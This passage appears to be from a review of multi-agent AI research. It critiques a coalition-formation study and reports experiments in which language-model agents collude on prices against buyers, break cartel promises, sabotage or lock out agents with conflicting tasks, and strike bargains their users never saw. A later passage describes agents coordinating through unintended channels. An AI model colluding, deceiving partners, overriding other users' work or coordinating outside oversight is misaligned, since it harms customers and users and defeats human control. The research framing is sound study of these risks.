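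Guo and colleagues obtained these percentages by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, not by calculating what they would earn. The two tests give very different answers. Agent 1 has scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so it gets 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 alone. Its best partner is agent 4, which raises the group's score for factual knowledge to 0.81. The pair is then worth 0.75 − 0.37 = 0.38, or 0.19 each. No agent can get more than 0.20 in a group with others, and even the weakest gets 0.51 alone, so the only Nash-stable partition under the formula is the one in which all six agents are alone.

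The agents formed 2.8 groups on average, so all six could have been alone in at most 36% of episodes, and only if every other episode ended in a single group. At least half of the outcomes that Guo and colleagues counted as stable were therefore not stable by their own formula. In an episode they present as a success, agent 1 leaves a payoff of 0.57 to join agents 2 and 3 because its mathematics complements their factual knowledge, but the formula gives each member of the resulting group 0.04.

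Another weakness in the link between the theory and the experiment is that the agents' margins of error were larger than the proof allows. Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a stable partition exists if agents can reliably tell which of two groups is better whenever the payoffs differ. The proof requires the margin of error to be less than half the smallest payoff difference. They put that difference at about 0.08, so the margin must be below 0.04, but the measured margins were about 0.15 for GPT-4 and Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. The smallest difference is also much less than 0.08, since agent 1 gets 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3, a difference of about 0.003.

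Guo and colleagues accept that the guarantee does not apply and offer a second theorem, which gives a probability of at least 35%. This calculation uses an estimate of 0.90 from the same episodes, so the observed 73.2% is a weak test of the bound. The margins of error also cannot explain why the agents formed groups at all. Being alone was better by more than 0.3, which agents with errors of 0.22 should have detected. They seem to have given more weight to complementary skills than the formula does.

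The experiment does measure whether agents settle on an answer. Asked the same question repeatedly, they gave the same reply 64% of the time with the direct prompt and 86% with the structured one, and the share of stable episodes rose accordingly. That share fell from 73.2% to 41.5% when Guo and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's replies more random, and from 82.3% to 57.2% as the number of agents rose from four to ten. Consistency is useful, but an agent that always said it wanted to stay would look perfectly stable in any group. In a better test, researchers would set agents' payoffs by the formula, tell the agents so, and calculate whether any of them could gain by moving.

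They also found that mixed groups answered more questions correctly, scoring 0.81 against 0.68 to 0.76 for groups built on a single model, a result that does not depend on the formula. Such gains depend on members telling each other what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one member favoured the better one. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The usual argument for large coalitions is that a merged group can do anything its members could do separately, which assumes that they pool their information.

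*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) studies how a planner chooses which group of agents to call on. Eslami has so far tested the method only in a simulation without language models.

### Sellers who keep prices high

When several firms sell identical goods, buyers choose the cheapest, so in a single round the firms undercut each other until the price is close to cost. If the game repeats, patient firms can keep the price high. Suppose k firms share a monopoly profit of 1 per round. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost 1 in that round, but price competition then leaves every firm with no profit. A firm that keeps the price high earns 1/k every round, which is worth 1/(k(1 − δ)) in total with discount factor δ. The high price is self-enforcing if δ ≥ 1 − 1/k. The patience required rises with the number of firms, from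 1/2 for two firms to 4/5 for five and 7/8 for eight.

Anthropic put between three and eight Claude agents in a pricing game where they all paid the same wholesale price and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. A public price list lets sellers signal the price they want and see at once when another seller undercuts it.

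Anthropic gives neither the number of runs nor the size of the price rise, so this experiment shows only that such collusion can happen. In another study, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22% with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The decline after three fits the formula, but the rise from two to three does not. Five firms run by GPT-4 did better in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where average prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash equilibrium. Those firms chose quantities instead of prices, and raising output usually takes less business from rivals than undercutting them does.

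*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found collusion even with a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1, in a game that started near the competitive price and ran for 300 rounds. Agents can also collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they rose much further with the one that stressed long-run profit than with the one that pointed out that lower prices increase sales. The agents understood this effect with either prompt, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to.

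Simpler learning programs usually end up at the competitive price when goods are identical. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language-model agents can keep prices above that level, depending on how a firm sets them up and which competitors they face. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the risk of high prices. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* matched language-model agents with a simpler learning program, the two kinds never sustained high prices within 1,000 rounds, because the simpler program did not respond to the language-model agents' attempts to coordinate.

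Copies of one model can easily match each other's choices because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. This can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk to each other, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at once, which greatly reduced their rewards.

### Cartels without a court

Agents, like firms, cannot enforce explicit price agreements, and agents break them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs simulations in which agents manage competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, could email each other under pseudonyms during a simulated year. All three bought drinks for $1.50. According to Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others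 agreed, and it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and gave it a chance to take its rivals' customers.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 finished with the most money on average, though its broken deals may not have been the reason. It noted at one point that price-fixing could be illegal but later proposed price floors.

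Models differ in how readily they form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of one simulation, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. The tendency therefore fell and then rose across these models, and training probably has a lot to do with it.

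An outsider who can read the messages may be able to tell which promises players will keep. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the board game Diplomacy by combining the players' messages with what each player stands to gain by keeping its word.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

In the pricing game, the agents had a common interest in high prices. Anthropic also studied agents with incompatible instructions. It told three copies of one model to convert the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

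With every model, the agents soon came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to interfere with each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to settle the matter, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end. The agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others were following instructions of their own. Many then apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

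In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later gave back what it had taken, so a high rate of truces does not mean that an agent was peaceful throughout. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at getting along, and may use force sooner.

Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest that the best-performing programming language would win. The losers kept to the result, although nothing forced them to. The agent working in Rust won, having looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It gained by bargaining over the rules, much as proposers gain in the contract theorems.

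Whether such a truce is good for users depends on its terms. Asking a person to decide returns the choice to the people who gave the conflicting instructions. In the contest, two agents gave up what their users had asked for because of a deal those users never saw.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

*CoopEval* strongly supports the view that enforcement helps agents cooperate, since the same models' score rose from 0.07 to 0.80 when they could sign contracts. But agents that meet repeatedly and can see what the others do may cooperate without enforcement. Repetition alone raised the score to 0.59, and the sellers who matched prices did so without contracts or conversation.

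The other reading is that agents able to cooperate with each other can also do so at the expense of buyers or users. Both readings can be true, because they describe the same ability and differ only in whose payoffs count. For example, in the traditional story behind *CoopEval*'s version of the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices, and the score is 1 when both charge the maximum. Contracts raised the score from 0.06 to 0.71. The prompts mentioned only numbers, so the agents had no reason to think of customers. The higher score is a success for the players, but if the numbers were real prices, the sellers would be acting as a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason.

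One advantage of enforced contracts is that a court or platform can refuse to enforce those that harm outsiders, as courts do with cartel agreements. That would not have stopped the agents that matched prices through public listings. The pricing studies suggest that more sellers, different kinds of program and prompts that draw attention to competition could make such coordination harder. Some of these would also hinder cooperation that people want. In *CoopEval*, for instance, the diverse starting population cooperated less than the one left after selection.

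Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to work together may make them too ready to follow a group, while training them to compete may encourage conflict and exploitation. Unwanted coordination has already had effects outside test environments. In incidents that came to light in 2026, agents from more than one company were each supposed to work independently but coordinated through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose.
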